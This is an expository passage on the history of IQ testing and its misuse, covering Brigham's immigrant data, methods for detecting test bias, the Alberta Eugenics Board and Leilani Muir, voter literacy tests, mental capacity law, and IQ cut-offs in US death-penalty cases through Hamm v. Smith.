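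Brigham also had the results of 4,893 men who had taken both tests. On the common scale, their Alpha results averaged 10.8 and their Beta results 12.2, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, or about 7 points on a modern IQ scale. He replied that he had used only the Beta results for these men, and that any others whom the examiners had wrongly graded on Alpha were too few to change the averages much. That is a fair defence of the averages, but not of the individual score of a man who lost 7 points because nobody had time to send him to the other test.

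Brigham considered whether the tests favoured people used to American ways, and did not think it mattered: "Inability to respond to a 'typically American' situation is obviously an undesirable trait." But on that view the tests measured how American a man had become, whereas Brigham drew a conclusion about inborn intelligence.

Brigham then divided Europeans into three supposed races, Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean, by estimating the share of each race's "blood" in every country. He admitted he was a novice in anthropology when he made these estimates. "Nordics" from non-English-speaking countries scored on average 1.3 points higher than "Alpines" and 1.5 higher than "Mediterraneans", and he concluded that race, not language, explained the difference. However, northern Europeans had mostly arrived earlier, and he did not compare men from different countries who had been in the United States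 equally long.

Critics answered him quickly. In a 1924 review reproduced in Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, the educator Horace Mann Bond argued that governments spent the least on schooling the lowest-scoring groups. The anthropologist Franz Boas, quoted in JTA's *Digest of public opinion on Jewish matters*, objected that such tests could not separate heredity from experience. JTA's *Nordic superiority theory is exploded by facts revealed in scientific test* reports that a researcher named Hirsch studied children in four Massachusetts factory towns and found that Polish Jews had the highest average, ahead of Swedes and English. His results are not directly comparable with Goddard's, because the Jewish adults whom Goddard had classed as feebleminded were different people, but the children were attending American schools and the adults had just arrived by ship.

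In 1930 Brigham withdrew his conclusions. He wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between national or racial groups, and that his own study was "without foundation". He now thought psychologists should use a test in a given language only to compare people who had had an equal opportunity to learn that language. Congress had already restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924, though historians disagree about how much the tests influenced the law.

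### Testing a test for bias

Brigham's critics showed that his averages did not prove inborn differences, but the averages do not prove that a test is biased either. One group may score lower because the questions are unfair to it, or because hunger, lead poisoning or bad schools have left its members with less of the ability. A tape measure can show that children who went hungry are shorter than other children without being biased. To show bias, a researcher must find people from different groups who are equal in the ability but have different expected scores.

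Psychologists call the absence of such differences measurement invariance. For a single question, it requires that

chance of a correct answer, given ability and group = chance of a correct answer, given ability alone

In other words, equally able people should be equally likely to answer a question correctly, whatever group they belong to. Suppose a reasoning test asks, "Toboggan is to snow as canoe is to what?" Two groups of ten-year-olds reason equally well, but one grew up speaking English and the other began learning it two years ago. This invented table sorts the children by their scores on the rest of the test and shows how many get the question right.

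| Score on the other questions | Grew up with English | Learned English recently |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 15% |
| Middle | 65% | 35% |
| High | 90% | 55% |

In each row, the children who learned English recently do worse on the toboggan question than others with the same score. Many of them can see how an object relates to the surface it travels on but don't know what a toboggan is. A test maker who finds this pattern can replace the toboggan with a boat or drop the question.

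Researchers can also check whole subtests. Suppose ability is measured in standard deviations from the average, and the expected scores on a vocabulary subtest are:

grew up with English: 10 + 2 × ability

learned English recently: 8 + 2 × ability

The multiplier is the same in both formulas, so a given difference in ability goes with the same difference in expected score in each group. But the starting points differ, so a child who learned English recently can expect to score two points lower than an equally able classmate. Researchers detect this by comparing the gap in vocabulary with the gaps on other subtests. If the two groups do equally well at patterns and memory, a difference in general ability cannot explain why one is two points behind in vocabulary.

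In 2010 the Dutch psychologists Jelte Wicherts and Conor Dolan reanalysed data from a study that had reported little bias in an IQ test given to ethnic minority children in the Netherlands. They compared the starting points as well as the multipliers and found severe bias, which shows why both parts of the formula matter. Wicherts and colleagues had also found in 2004 that invariance generally failed between generations, so the same score did not mean the same thing in people tested decades apart. Invariance does hold in other cases, at least roughly. Dolan found in 2000 that it was tenable for Black and white American children on a Wechsler test, and the study of German pupils' declining scores found it for pupils tested ten years apart.

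These methods are good at detecting bias in some of a test's questions, but they can miss bias that affects all of them. The researcher who matched the ten-year-olds used the rest of the test to judge their ability. If poor English had lowered their scores on every question, each question would have looked fair compared with the others. Similarly, a disadvantage that lowers scores on each subtest in proportion to its loading on g looks exactly like a difference in g. Invariance also doesn't show why groups differ, and a test can be invariant even when a large difference between groups comes entirely from poverty.

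Accurate prediction does not rule out bias. A test in English may predict newcomers' grades as well as it predicts anyone else's, because their lessons are in English too.

### Translation and tests without words

Translating a test removes one disadvantage but can create others. Researchers in the 1920s gave a school test in English and Italian for *A Comparison of the Detroit First Grade Tests*, translating the instructions as literally as possible. A literal translation can still change how hard a question is, because an everyday word in one language may have only a rare equivalent in another. Goddard noticed that some immigrants had to repeat lists of digits whose names were much longer in their own languages than in English. Nick Ellis and Richard Hennelly showed in 1980 that longer names make digits harder to remember. People who spoke both Welsh and English remembered fewer digits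 in Welsh, in which the names of numbers take longer to say. A translated test therefore needs new norms, and its makers have to check that its questions still measure the same thing.

Psychologists have also tried to avoid language altogether. The British psychologist John Raven published one such test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, in 1938. Each question is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person picks the piece that completes the pattern. In 2007, Michelle Dawson and colleagues gave autistic children and adults both this test and the Wechsler scales, in which an examiner asks many of the questions aloud. The autistic participants did far better on the matrices, whereas people without autism did about equally well on both. Some of the autistic children would have counted as intellectually disabled by the Wechsler scales but not by the matrices.

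Dawson and colleagues concluded that psychologists had underestimated autistic people's intelligence. In 2009, Sven Bölte and colleagues found a much smaller gap, and only among autistic people with low Wechsler scores, the group a low cut-off would affect. The matrices also measure just one kind of reasoning, while a Wechsler score covers several abilities. A person may be unusually good at finding visual patterns and still have difficulty with other problems, so neither score is automatically the true one.

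Culture affects scores even on nonverbal tests such as Raven's matrices. During the twentieth century, scores on Raven's matrices rose faster than scores on most verbal tests, which would be surprising if the puzzles measured an ability that experience cannot change. Studies of school reforms found that schooling also raises scores on tests of abstract reasoning. People who have spent years with diagrams, tables and worksheets already know to look along the rows and down the columns, while others have to work this out during the test.

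### Bias claims in American courts

In the 1960s, California schools tested many Spanish-speaking children in English and put those with low scores in classes for children with an intellectual disability. Nine Mexican American children sued in *Diana v. State Board of Education*. When an examiner retested them and let them use Spanish as well as English, most scored above the cut-off. The state settled the case in 1970 and agreed to test children in their home language.

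The children in *Larry P. v. Riles* were Black and spoke English, so translating the tests could not settle the case. Black children made up a far larger share of California's special classes than of its total school enrollment. In 1979, federal judge Robert Peckham found that the state had not shown that its IQ tests were valid for placing Black children in these classes. He barred schools from using the tests for that purpose without the court's approval. An appeals court upheld the main part of his ruling in 1984.

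John Grady, a judge in Chicago, reached the opposite result in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (Pase) v. Hannon* in 1980. The two named plaintiffs had spent several years in special classes before a new evaluation found that they had normal intelligence and treatable learning difficulties. Grady went through the test questions, decided that only a few were biased against Black children, and ruled for the schools. But reading a question is a poor way to find out whether it is biased, because equally able children may do very differently on one that looks fair and equally well on one that looks unfair.

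Prosecutors have since used the claim that tests are biased against minorities to argue for executing people. A low score can exempt a prisoner from execution on the grounds of intellectual disability. Sanger (2015), in *IQ, Intelligence Tests, "Ethnic Adjustments" and Atkins*, describes prosecution experts who said that courts should add points, generally between five and fifteen, to the scores of Black and Latino defendants. Florida's highest court accepted in 2010 that a man's low scores could be discounted because IQ tests tend to underestimate the intelligence of African Americans. In Texas, an expert raised the score of a defendant named Hernandez from 62 to 70 to fit "Mexican norms". A federal appeals court upheld his death sentence, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

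An adjustment of this kind treats the whole difference between two groups' averages as error in the test. Suppose one group averages ten points less than another, and four of those points come from biased questions and six from poverty and poor health. Correcting for the bias would raise a man in the lower-scoring group from 65 to 69, but an expert who adds all ten points puts him at 75. Even the four-point correction is an average, so it would be too small for some men and too large for others.

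Sanger, a defence lawyer, similarly argues that childhood abuse, poverty and trauma lower intellectual ability itself, and that people who have suffered them are common on death row. Adding points to a defendant's score because of race would then hide a real disability. He thinks such damage can also pass from parents to children through changes in how genes work. The evidence for this in humans is much weaker, but his objection doesn't depend on it. He also argues that adjusting scores by race violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, since courts do not let employers or schools do it. California banned such adjustments in death-penalty cases in 2020.

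Separate norms can be reasonable for other purposes. In the 1920s, Jones wanted to know how well a normal child of immigrant parents in her part of Pennsylvania should be expected to do on the Stanford-Binet (*A Vocabulary Study of Children in a Foreign Industrial Community*). This could keep her from diagnosing a disability in a child who simply knew little English. The Texas expert used separate norms to argue that a disability was absent.

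A psychologist who suspects that language has lowered someone's score can look for evidence about that person rather than about his ethnic group. She can test him in his stronger language, or in both languages, and ask people who know him how he manages money, work and conversation. His relatives may know whether he learned to talk late or struggled at a school where everyone spoke his language.

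## Test scores in sterilisation, voting and legal capacity

Psychologists can correct a misleading test score before anyone acts on it if they look for evidence of the error. In Alberta, Canada, officials often had such evidence in their files but acted on the diagnosis anyway. Between 1929 and 1972, surgeons there sterilised more than 2,800 people on the orders of a government board.

### The Alberta Eugenics Board

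Alberta's legislature passed the Sexual Sterilization Act in 1928. Its supporters were eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children and believed that low intelligence ran in families. The Act set up a board of four people, soon known as the Eugenics Board, that could order the sterilisation of patients in mental hospitals. To order a sterilisation, all four had to agree that the patient could safely go home if there was no danger of her passing on her disability. The philosopher John MacEachran, who had taken courses with Binet in Paris, chaired the Board until 1965.

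At first the Board needed the patient's consent, or a relative's if the patient could not give it. In 1937 the legislature dropped this requirement for people labelled "mentally defective", meaning that their minds had not fully developed by the age of eighteen. Patients diagnosed with psychosis kept the right to refuse. Caulfield and Robertson explain in *Eugenic Policies in Alberta* (1996) that the same amendment let the Board act to prevent "mental injury" to a future child, so it no longer had to claim that a disability was hereditary.

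The label greatly affected whether a person was sterilised. Grekul, Krahn and Odynak (2004), in *Sterilizing the “Feeble-minded”*, found that surgeons sterilised 89 per cent of the people the Board approved when nobody's consent was required, but only 15 per cent when the patient's own consent was the sole condition.

Nearly all the cases came from four institutions. A mental hospital at Ponoka sent 60 per cent of them. The Provincial Training School in Red Deer, which housed children and teenagers, sent 21 per cent, and almost none of its residents had a right to refuse. Women made up 54 per cent of cases, although most residents of these institutions were men. Indigenous people made up 6 per cent of cases but 2 or 3 per cent of Alberta's population. Doctors labelled 77 per cent of the Indigenous patients mentally defective, compared with 55 per cent of patients overall.

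Historians give slightly different totals for the Board's approvals. *Leilani Muir versus the Philosopher King* (Wahlsten, 1997) cites a newspaper report that the Board approved 4,725 of 4,800 cases, while the Board's own final report gives 4,739 approvals. The count by Grekul and colleagues may explain both figures. The Board considered 4,785 people, rejected no one and postponed its decision on 60, which leaves 4,725 approvals. It later approved 14 of those 60, which makes 4,739.

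According to Wahlsten, the Board spent about an hour on each case in its early years and five minutes or less after 1937. Grekul and colleagues estimate that it averaged at most 13 minutes per case over the whole period. In so short a time, the four members could do little more than confirm an institution's recommendation.

### What the IQ test contributed

In *Mere Guesswork*, Reichardt, Stam and Tan-MacNeill (2023) dispute the claim, made by many historians, that the Board used an IQ of 70 as its cut-off. They went through the 861 surviving case files, about a fifth of the total, and found 154 people with a diagnosis of mental deficiency, 126 of whom had an IQ score. The scores ranged from 12 to 92 and averaged 56. The Board approved ten people with scores of 70 or more for sterilisation without consent.

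The Board also approved all 25 people in this group whom nobody had tested. Some were deaf or did not speak enough English. In one file, a member of staff wrote that the hospital had no tests "applicable to Indians". Staff thought a test unnecessary for other patients because they seemed so "obviously defective". In 1949, after twenty years of work, the Board was still discussing whether to define the label by IQ.

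Examiners considered a child's family and behaviour as well as test scores. Edward Kibblewhite, a social worker who tested many children for the Board and later joined it, described two boys in a 1937 thesis. One was a bank manager's son with an IQ of 76. Kibblewhite praised the boy's "stable, cultured home atmosphere" and recommended that he stay at an ordinary school. The other boy, who scored 75 and then 71 on a second test, came from a poor family and was accused of stealing horses. Kibblewhite classed him as a "high-grade defective". The one-point gap between their first scores was far too small to explain the difference in treatment.

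Reichardt and colleagues conclude that tests mattered less than judgements about conduct and social position. Their evidence rules out a fixed cut-off, but it cannot show how much the scores mattered. The Board never rejected anyone, so historians have no rejected cases to compare with the approved ones. High scores may also have kept some children from reaching the Board, and those children have no files. David Gibson, a psychologist who served on the Board in the late 1960s, recalled that institutions most often justified a request by citing a level of ability that typically meant an IQ below 60.

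Lewis Terman, the American psychologist who created the Stanford-Binet, rejected a fixed cut-off in *The Binet Scale and the Diagnosis of Feeble-Mindedness* (1917). He wrote that any psychologist who had once hoped for an infallible standard of fitness to live outside an institution, such as an IQ of 75, must have given up that hope. But he also criticised the usual alternative, which was to ask whether someone could manage his affairs with ordinary prudence, because the answer would depend on inherited money, helpful friends and even the price of food. Officials in Alberta could use either standard, citing a child's low score or, if her score was too high, her behaviour.

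### Leilani Muir

Leilani Muir grew up in a poor family, and her mother kept food from her. She stole food from other children at school, but a guidance clinic noted that she was "not reported as a school problem". In July 1955, just before Leilani's eleventh birthday, her mother left her at the Provincial Training School. Nobody had given her an IQ test. In the space on the admission form for facts indicating mental deficiency, the school's superintendent, L. J. le Vann, wrote only "Pleasant looking child. Talks easily and volubly." A month later, the clinic told him that a psychiatrist who had seen her suspected an emotional problem instead.

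In November 1957, when Muir was 13, staff took her to Calgary for an IQ test. Her file gives scores of 70 on the verbal half, 64 on the less verbal half and 64 overall, but does not name the test. Wahlsten describes the conditions as most unfavourable. Muir had a long drive to a strange city, and the people who tested her knew that she would soon go before the Board. Children at the school generally knew what such a trip meant. The file also records that she was doing very well in class and was good at reading, spelling and arithmetic.

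A week after the test, the Board saw her briefly and ordered her sterilisation. A surgeon operated in January 1959. Staff told her only that he would remove her appendix. He removed that too, although it was healthy.

Muir left the school in 1965, against le Vann's wishes, and later married. She spent years trying to find out why she could not have children and whether doctors could reverse the damage. In 1989 she sought help for depression and scored 89 on the Wechsler adult test, which she took as part of an assessment for group therapy.

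She then sued the province. Alberta accepted that it owed her damages for the sterilisation but left the amount to the court. In January 1996 Justice Joanne Veit awarded her 740,780 Canadian dollars, and she later awarded another 230,000 for legal costs. Veit found that Muir had normal intelligence and that the school had wrongly confined her for ten years. According to City Museum Edmonton's *Leilani Muir and Eugenics in Alberta* (2023), Muir was the first person to win such a case against the province.

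Random error cannot explain the 25 points between her two overall scores. If each test had a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 3 points, the typical error in the difference between them would be:

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

The gap is about six times that size, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred million cases. Even with an SEM of 4.5, which better fits the retest results for people with low IQs, it would do so in only about one in 12,000.

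Several other causes could have contributed. Muir may have been frightened in 1957, and she had received little schooling by then. The two tests may have differed in difficulty, and her abilities may have improved after she left the institution. Her score in middle age cannot show how able she was at 13. The school reports and the psychiatrist's opinion, both of which le Vann had before the operation, are better evidence of that because they date from the 1950s.

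### Whether an accurate score would have justified the operation

A more accurate test might not have saved Muir, because the Board also approved the sterilisation of people with higher scores. One boy whose case came up at her trial had scored 76 despite a severe hearing loss. Margaret Thompson, a geneticist and former Board member, testified that she had approved his sterilisation partly because the school reported that he was a poor worker. Muir needed a fair procedure as well as a fair test, with an independent person to speak for her, a Board that asked why her schoolwork did not match her score, and a right of appeal to a court.

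Even if Muir's IQ really had been 64 and a fair hearing had confirmed it, the eugenic argument would have been weak. Reginald Langdon-Down, a British medical expert, had pointed out in the 1920s that most people with a mental disability had parents without one. The score also could not show whether she would be able to bring up a child, especially with help. And if she did need to avoid pregnancy at 13, that did not require making her permanently infertile.

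The Board also ordered operations on people whose diagnosis was not in doubt but gave no reason to operate. It approved the removal of testicular tissue from at least fifteen male patients with Down syndrome, although doctors already believed such patients were infertile. Le Vann wanted the tissue for a research project.

In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to authorise the sterilisation of a woman known as Eve, who had an intellectual disability and could not make the decision herself. Her mother had requested the authorisation. The judges held that a court could act only for Eve's benefit, and there was no evidence that her health would suffer without the operation. Their reasoning did not depend on how low her IQ was.

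In ruling for Muir, Veit treated the false label of "moron" as an injury in itself. That was fair to Muir, but it could suggest that patients who had been correctly diagnosed had less to complain of. Hundreds of others sued, and according to Lexpert, their lawyers argued that every sterilisation the Board had ordered was wrongful. In 1998 the government introduced a bill to limit their compensation. According to Historyofrights.ca, a public outcry made it withdraw the bill within a day, and it later agreed to a settlement of 80 million dollars.

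In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman. Examiners had given her a mental age of nine and her mother one of just under eight, and a social worker thought that Buck's baby daughter did not look quite normal. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The daughter made her school's honour roll before she died at eight. The Court has never formally overruled the decision.

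### Literacy tests for voters

Governments have also used tests to decide who may vote. From the 1890s, southern American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from the polls. A registrar could ask one applicant to read a simple sentence and another to explain a difficult passage of the state constitution, and he alone judged the answers. Several states exempted men whose ancestors could vote before the Civil War, which protected white men who could not read.

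In 1959 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld North Carolina's literacy test in *Lassiter v. Northampton County*. The judges said that literacy and intelligence are not the same, but thought a state could reasonably want voters who could read about public affairs. They considered only the test as written in the law and did not decide whether registrars gave it fairly. In 1965 the Voting Rights Act suspended such tests in places where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964.

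New York's literacy test was flawed even when given honestly, because it had to be in English. In *Cardona v. Power*, the U.S. Supreme Court described a woman who had gone to school in Puerto Rico and lived in New York since 1948. She could read and write Spanish, but the election board refused to register her. Her result accurately showed that she was not literate in English, but she could follow the campaign in Spanish, so it did not show that she knew too little to choose a candidate.

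Senator Robert Kennedy of New York proposed a remedy, which Congress added to the Voting Rights Act. It barred states from using an English test to turn away anyone who had completed sixth grade in a Puerto Rican school that taught in another language. Some New York voters challenged the provision, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966). Gillman, Graber and Whittington note that Congress had not established that New York was discriminating unconstitutionally against Spanish speakers. The majority held that Congress did not need to establish this, and that it could reasonably conclude that people who read Spanish-language newspapers and listened to Spanish-language radio were as well informed as other voters.

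The new rule replaced a test with a school record, which is also a rough measure. It did not help someone who left school after fifth grade and then taught himself to read. But an official could check a certificate without judging anyone's mind, which left less room for prejudice.

In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that even an impartial literacy test would be unfair to Black adults whom the county had sent to inferior segregated schools. Otherwise, a state could deny people a proper education and then use their lack of one to keep them from voting. Congress suspended literacy tests nationwide in 1970 and banned them permanently in 1975. People who cannot read must still obey the law and pay taxes, so they have as much reason as anyone to want a say in who governs them.

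### Asking about one decision

Some people cannot make certain decisions for themselves. To identify them, many legal systems now assess whether a person can make a particular decision when it has to be made. An English judge applied a test of this kind in 1993 to a man known as C, who had schizophrenia and a gangrenous foot. C believed he had once been a great doctor, but he understood that he might die without an amputation, and he refused it. The judge ruled that C was entitled to refuse, and C survived with his leg.

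The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, turned this approach into a general rule. An assessor must begin by assuming that the person can decide, and must try to help her, for example by using pictures or waiting until she is less tired. She lacks capacity only if she cannot do at least one of these things:

- understand the information that matters to the decision
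- remember it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate a choice

Her difficulty must also result from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. An unwise choice does not prove that she lacks capacity. If she does lack it, someone else makes that decision in her best interests.

The Act contains no IQ threshold. A woman with an IQ of 60 may be able to choose where to live but not how to invest a large inheritance. A professor with a high fever may be unable to consent to surgery on Tuesday but able to on Thursday. Assessors examine whether the person can make the particular decision, so they don't have to infer this from test tasks such as arranging blocks. This makes the Act's test clearly more valid than an IQ threshold, provided that assessors apply it properly.

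A decision-specific test can still lead to sterilisation. In 2013 an English judge decided the case of a man known as DE, who had a learning disability and a child with his long-term girlfriend. She found that he could consent to sex but could not weigh the choices about contraception. She authorised a vasectomy because he had consistently said that he did not want another child, and the fear of another pregnancy was putting his relationship and his independence at risk. Unlike the Alberta Board, the court heard from a lawyer acting for him, considered other forms of contraception and had to explain how the operation would benefit him.

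### How well assessors agree

A capacity test is of little use if the answer depends on who gives it. Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors see the same 100 patients and each finds 90 of them capable. If they assigned those verdicts at random, they would still agree about 82 patients on average. If they actually agree about 92, they agree about 10 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 18 more, so kappa is 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

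In 1997 Daniel Marson and colleagues showed five experienced doctors videos of older people answering questions about medical treatment, and asked for a general opinion of each person's competence. The doctors agreed 98 per cent of the time about healthy people, but only 56 per cent of the time about people with mild Alzheimer's disease (kappa 0.14). In a later study, the team asked doctors to apply specific legal standards, and agreement improved to a moderate level.

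Trained assessors who use a structured interview can do much better. Ruth Cairns and colleagues studied 55 patients recently admitted to a psychiatric hospital in London. Two researchers separately interviewed each patient, using standard questions about the patient's own treatment, and judged whether the patient had capacity. The kappa for their agreement was 0.82, which is high for this kind of judgement.

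Ordinary practice probably falls short of this. In a study published in 2004, Vanessa Raymont and colleagues interviewed patients on the medical wards of a London hospital and judged that 31 per cent lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. The doctors in charge had noticed only about a quarter of these. A House of Lords committee reported in 2014 that many professionals did not understand the Mental Capacity Act and were too cautious or paternalistic when they applied it. Such mistakes can lead doctors to accept a confused patient's consent or to overrule a patient who simply disagrees with them.

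Assessors who agree with one another may still be wrong, because they may share a prejudice. The requirement to "use or weigh" information leaves the most room for this. An assessor who thinks that no sensible person would refuse an amputation may conclude that a patient who refuses cannot have weighed the risks. An IQ test would probably give more consistent results, but a court would still have to guess whether someone who scored 64 could make a decision about a particular operation.

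### The objection from Article 12

Under Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity includes holding rights and exercising them. A man who owns a house but may not sell it without a guardian's permission has the first part but not the second. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that a state may not take away either part because of a person's mental capacity, meaning their ability to make decisions.

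The committee rejects decision-specific tests as well as IQ cut-offs. It argues that officials apply these tests mainly to people with disabilities, and that no assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind. It says states should instead offer support, such as plain explanations or a trusted friend who helps someone compare the options. If real efforts to find out what a person wants fail, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their own view of her best interests.

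Critics accept much of this but think the committee goes too far. In 2015 the psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that a complete ban on capacity tests could deprive people of their health, their liberty and even a defence to criminal charges. For example, a man with an infection may become delirious and pull out the drip that is keeping him alive. The committee could reply that his family knows he wants to live, so treating him respects his will. But a doctor would first have to decide that his refusal does not express what he really wants, which is very close to assessing his capacity.

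The complaint about discrimination is easier to address. A legislature could remove the requirement for an impairment of the mind or brain and apply the same test to everyone. The Essex Autonomy Project, a British research group, recommended such a change in 2014. The change would not remove all unfairness, because assessors would probably still question a disabled person's choices more often than a reckless businessman's.

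The objection about accuracy supports safeguards more clearly than a ban. If trained assessors agree most of the time, a second opinion and a right of appeal can catch some of their mistakes. A government that abolished assessments would still make mistakes, because it would hold some people to contracts they had not understood.

The case for abolishing capacity tests is stronger for voting, since one uninformed vote does little harm and a wrongful exclusion denies a citizen the vote. The United Kingdom abolished its common-law rule on mental incapacity and voting in 2006, so nobody there has to pass a capacity test to vote. A carer may not vote on behalf of someone who cannot decide for herself.

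Several countries have since changed their wider laws on legal capacity. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act, which came into force in 2023, replaced a system that dated from 1871. The Act keeps a decision-specific test but does not require a diagnosis. It also lets people appoint someone to help them decide, or to decide jointly with them, before a court considers letting anyone decide for them.

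Peru went further in 2018 by recognising the full legal capacity of adults with disabilities and replacing guardianship with support that people choose for themselves. Colombia passed a similar law in 2019. A Peruvian judge may still appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express her wishes, but only after real efforts to communicate with her have failed. The judge has to decide whether she can make her wishes known, but does not need to know how intelligent she is.

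## IQ cut-offs in American death-penalty law

A low IQ score put people in danger under Fletcher's rule and before the Alberta Eugenics Board, but in American death-penalty cases it can save a prisoner's life. No state may execute a person with an intellectual disability, because the courts consider such a person less to blame, not lower in moral standing. Defence lawyers therefore tend to argue that a client's IQ is lower than it looks, and prosecutors that it is higher. A prisoner who wins is spared only execution, and usually spends the rest of his life in prison with the same rights as other prisoners.

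### The three-part test

Daryl Atkins abducted, robbed and shot a man in Virginia. At his trial, one psychologist reported that Atkins had an IQ of 59, and another testified that his intelligence was at least average. The jury sentenced him to death. Juries could then treat a disability as a reason for mercy, but they did not have to. Atkins's lawyers argued that jurors could not reliably identify the defendants whose disability made a death sentence unjust, and they asked the Supreme Court to bar the death penalty for everyone with an intellectual disability.

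In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with an intellectual disability is "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the justices noted that 18 states with the death penalty had exempted people with an intellectual disability, up from two in 1989. They also thought that these executions did little to serve the purposes of punishment, because a person who has trouble reasoning and controlling his impulses is less blameworthy than other murderers and the threat of execution is less likely to deter him.

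The justices referred to a medical definition with three parts:

- intellectual functioning significantly below average
- significant limitations in at least two areas of adaptive functioning, such as communication, self-care or work
- onset before the age of 18

The Supreme Court left the states to write their own rules. In Alabama, for example, a prisoner must show that he more likely than not meets all three conditions for intellectual disability, the first of which the state defines as an IQ of 70 or below. Before 2002, a jury had to decide how much a defendant's disability reduced his blame. Courts now have to decide whether he counts as intellectually disabled, and many states use an IQ score as the cut-off.

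### Reading a score as a range

Florida's courts would not hear other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores, all between 71 and 80, so Florida could have executed him without considering how he managed everyday life.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Florida's strict IQ cut-off of 70 for two reasons. Florida treated an IQ score as final, although psychologists would also look at other evidence, and it ignored the test's standard error of measurement (SEM). If the SEM is 3 points, a man with a true score of 69 will score above 70 more than a third of the time.

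States may still use a cut-off of 70, but their courts must read each score as a range. If the range reaches 70, the score cannot settle the case, and the court must also consider the prisoner's adaptive functioning. The justices did not specify how wide the range should be. With a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 3 points, a score of 75 has a range of 72 to 78 at about 68% confidence and 69 to 81 at 95% confidence. Only the wider range includes 70 and would require the court to consider adaptive functioning.

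In the next case, two Texas courts disagreed about which scores to count. One credited six scores for Bobby Moore, which averaged 70.66, and found that he had an intellectual disability. The state's highest criminal court threw out all but two, a 74 and a 78. It accepted that the 74 had a range of 69 to 79, but dismissed the lower part because Moore might have been depressed during the test and had a reason to do badly.

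In *Moore v. Texas* (2017) the Supreme Court ruled that judges may not narrow a range in this way. It also objected to how the Texas judges had assessed Moore's adaptive functioning. They had used their own list of questions, such as whether a prisoner could lie effectively, which had no medical source. They had also stressed what Moore could do, including behaving well in prison, although the definition concerns what a person has difficulty doing. The Texas court ruled against Moore again. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that the Texas court had largely repeated its mistakes and that Moore did have an intellectual disability.

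### Joseph Smith's five scores

Neither decision explained what to do when a prisoner has several scores close to the line, which was the question in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith and an accomplice beat a man to death during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. He scored 75 (1979), 74 (1982), 72 (1998), 78 (2014) and 74 (2017) on five IQ tests, with the dates as reported by Good Morning America. He took the first two in his schooldays, long before he had any reason to fail, and his later scores are similar, so it is unlikely that he did badly on purpose.

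None of the five scores is 70 or below, but some of their ranges include 70. The psychologist who tested him in 1998 testified that his score of 72 meant an IQ of 69 to 75, a range of one standard error of measurement on either side. The 2017 score had a range of 70 to 79 at the 95 per cent confidence level and 71 to 78 at the 90 per cent level. A court could therefore treat the 2017 score as decisive if it used the 90 per cent range, but not if it used the 95 per cent range.

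Lawyers and judges have proposed several ways to turn such a set of scores into one figure. For Smith, the results are:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest score minus one SEM | 69 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 |
| Median (the middle score) | 74 |
| Mean (the average) | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Only the first method puts Smith at or below 70, and it is the hardest to defend. Suppose a man with a true score of 74 takes five tests, each with an SEM of 3. His lowest score will on average be between 70 and 71 by chance alone, and subtracting 3 points gives 67 or 68. The more tests he takes, the lower the result will be on average. Using the highest score has the opposite fault, since it will on average be more than 3 points too high.

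Alabama's lawyers also suggested looking for the overlap between the ranges. With an SEM of 3 for every test, Smith's five 95 per cent ranges overlap only from 72 to 78. But this method makes inconsistent scores look precise. The ranges around a 72 and an 83 overlap only from 77 to 78, even though scores that far apart should make a court less sure of the man's IQ.

A composite is an average converted back to the IQ scale. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, r, and there are n tests, the formula is:

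composite = 100 + (average score − 100) ÷ √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

Smith's five scores average 25.4 points below 100. If the tests correlate at 0.9, the square root is 0.96, and his composite score is 100 − 25.4 ÷ 0.96, or 73.5.

The composite is further from 100 than the average is because people's averages over five tests vary less than their scores on a single test. Someone may do badly on one test through bad luck, but few people do badly on all five. In this example the averages have a standard deviation of about 14.4 points instead of 15, so an average of 74.6 is rarer than a single score of 74.6. The same effect can put a man's overall IQ well below his subtest scores, but the effect is much smaller here because whole IQ tests correlate more strongly with one another than subtests do.

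A lower correlation gives a lower composite, and Smith's would fall to 70 at a correlation of about 0.65. Nobody knows the right figure for tests he took over 38 years, from childhood into adulthood. A low correlation over that long a period would also partly reflect real changes in people's abilities, whereas the formula assumes that all five scores measure one unchanging ability.

### Why the Supreme Court did not decide

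In 2021 a federal trial judge said Smith's case was close. Because the scores were not decisive, the judge considered Smith's adaptive functioning and found that Smith had an intellectual disability. An appeals court agreed. Alabama then asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and in 2025 the Court took up the question of how judges may consider the combined effect of several scores.

On 21 May 2026 the Court dismissed the case without answering the question it raised, so Smith will not be executed. Four justices dissented. PBS reports that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett sided with the Court's three liberal members.

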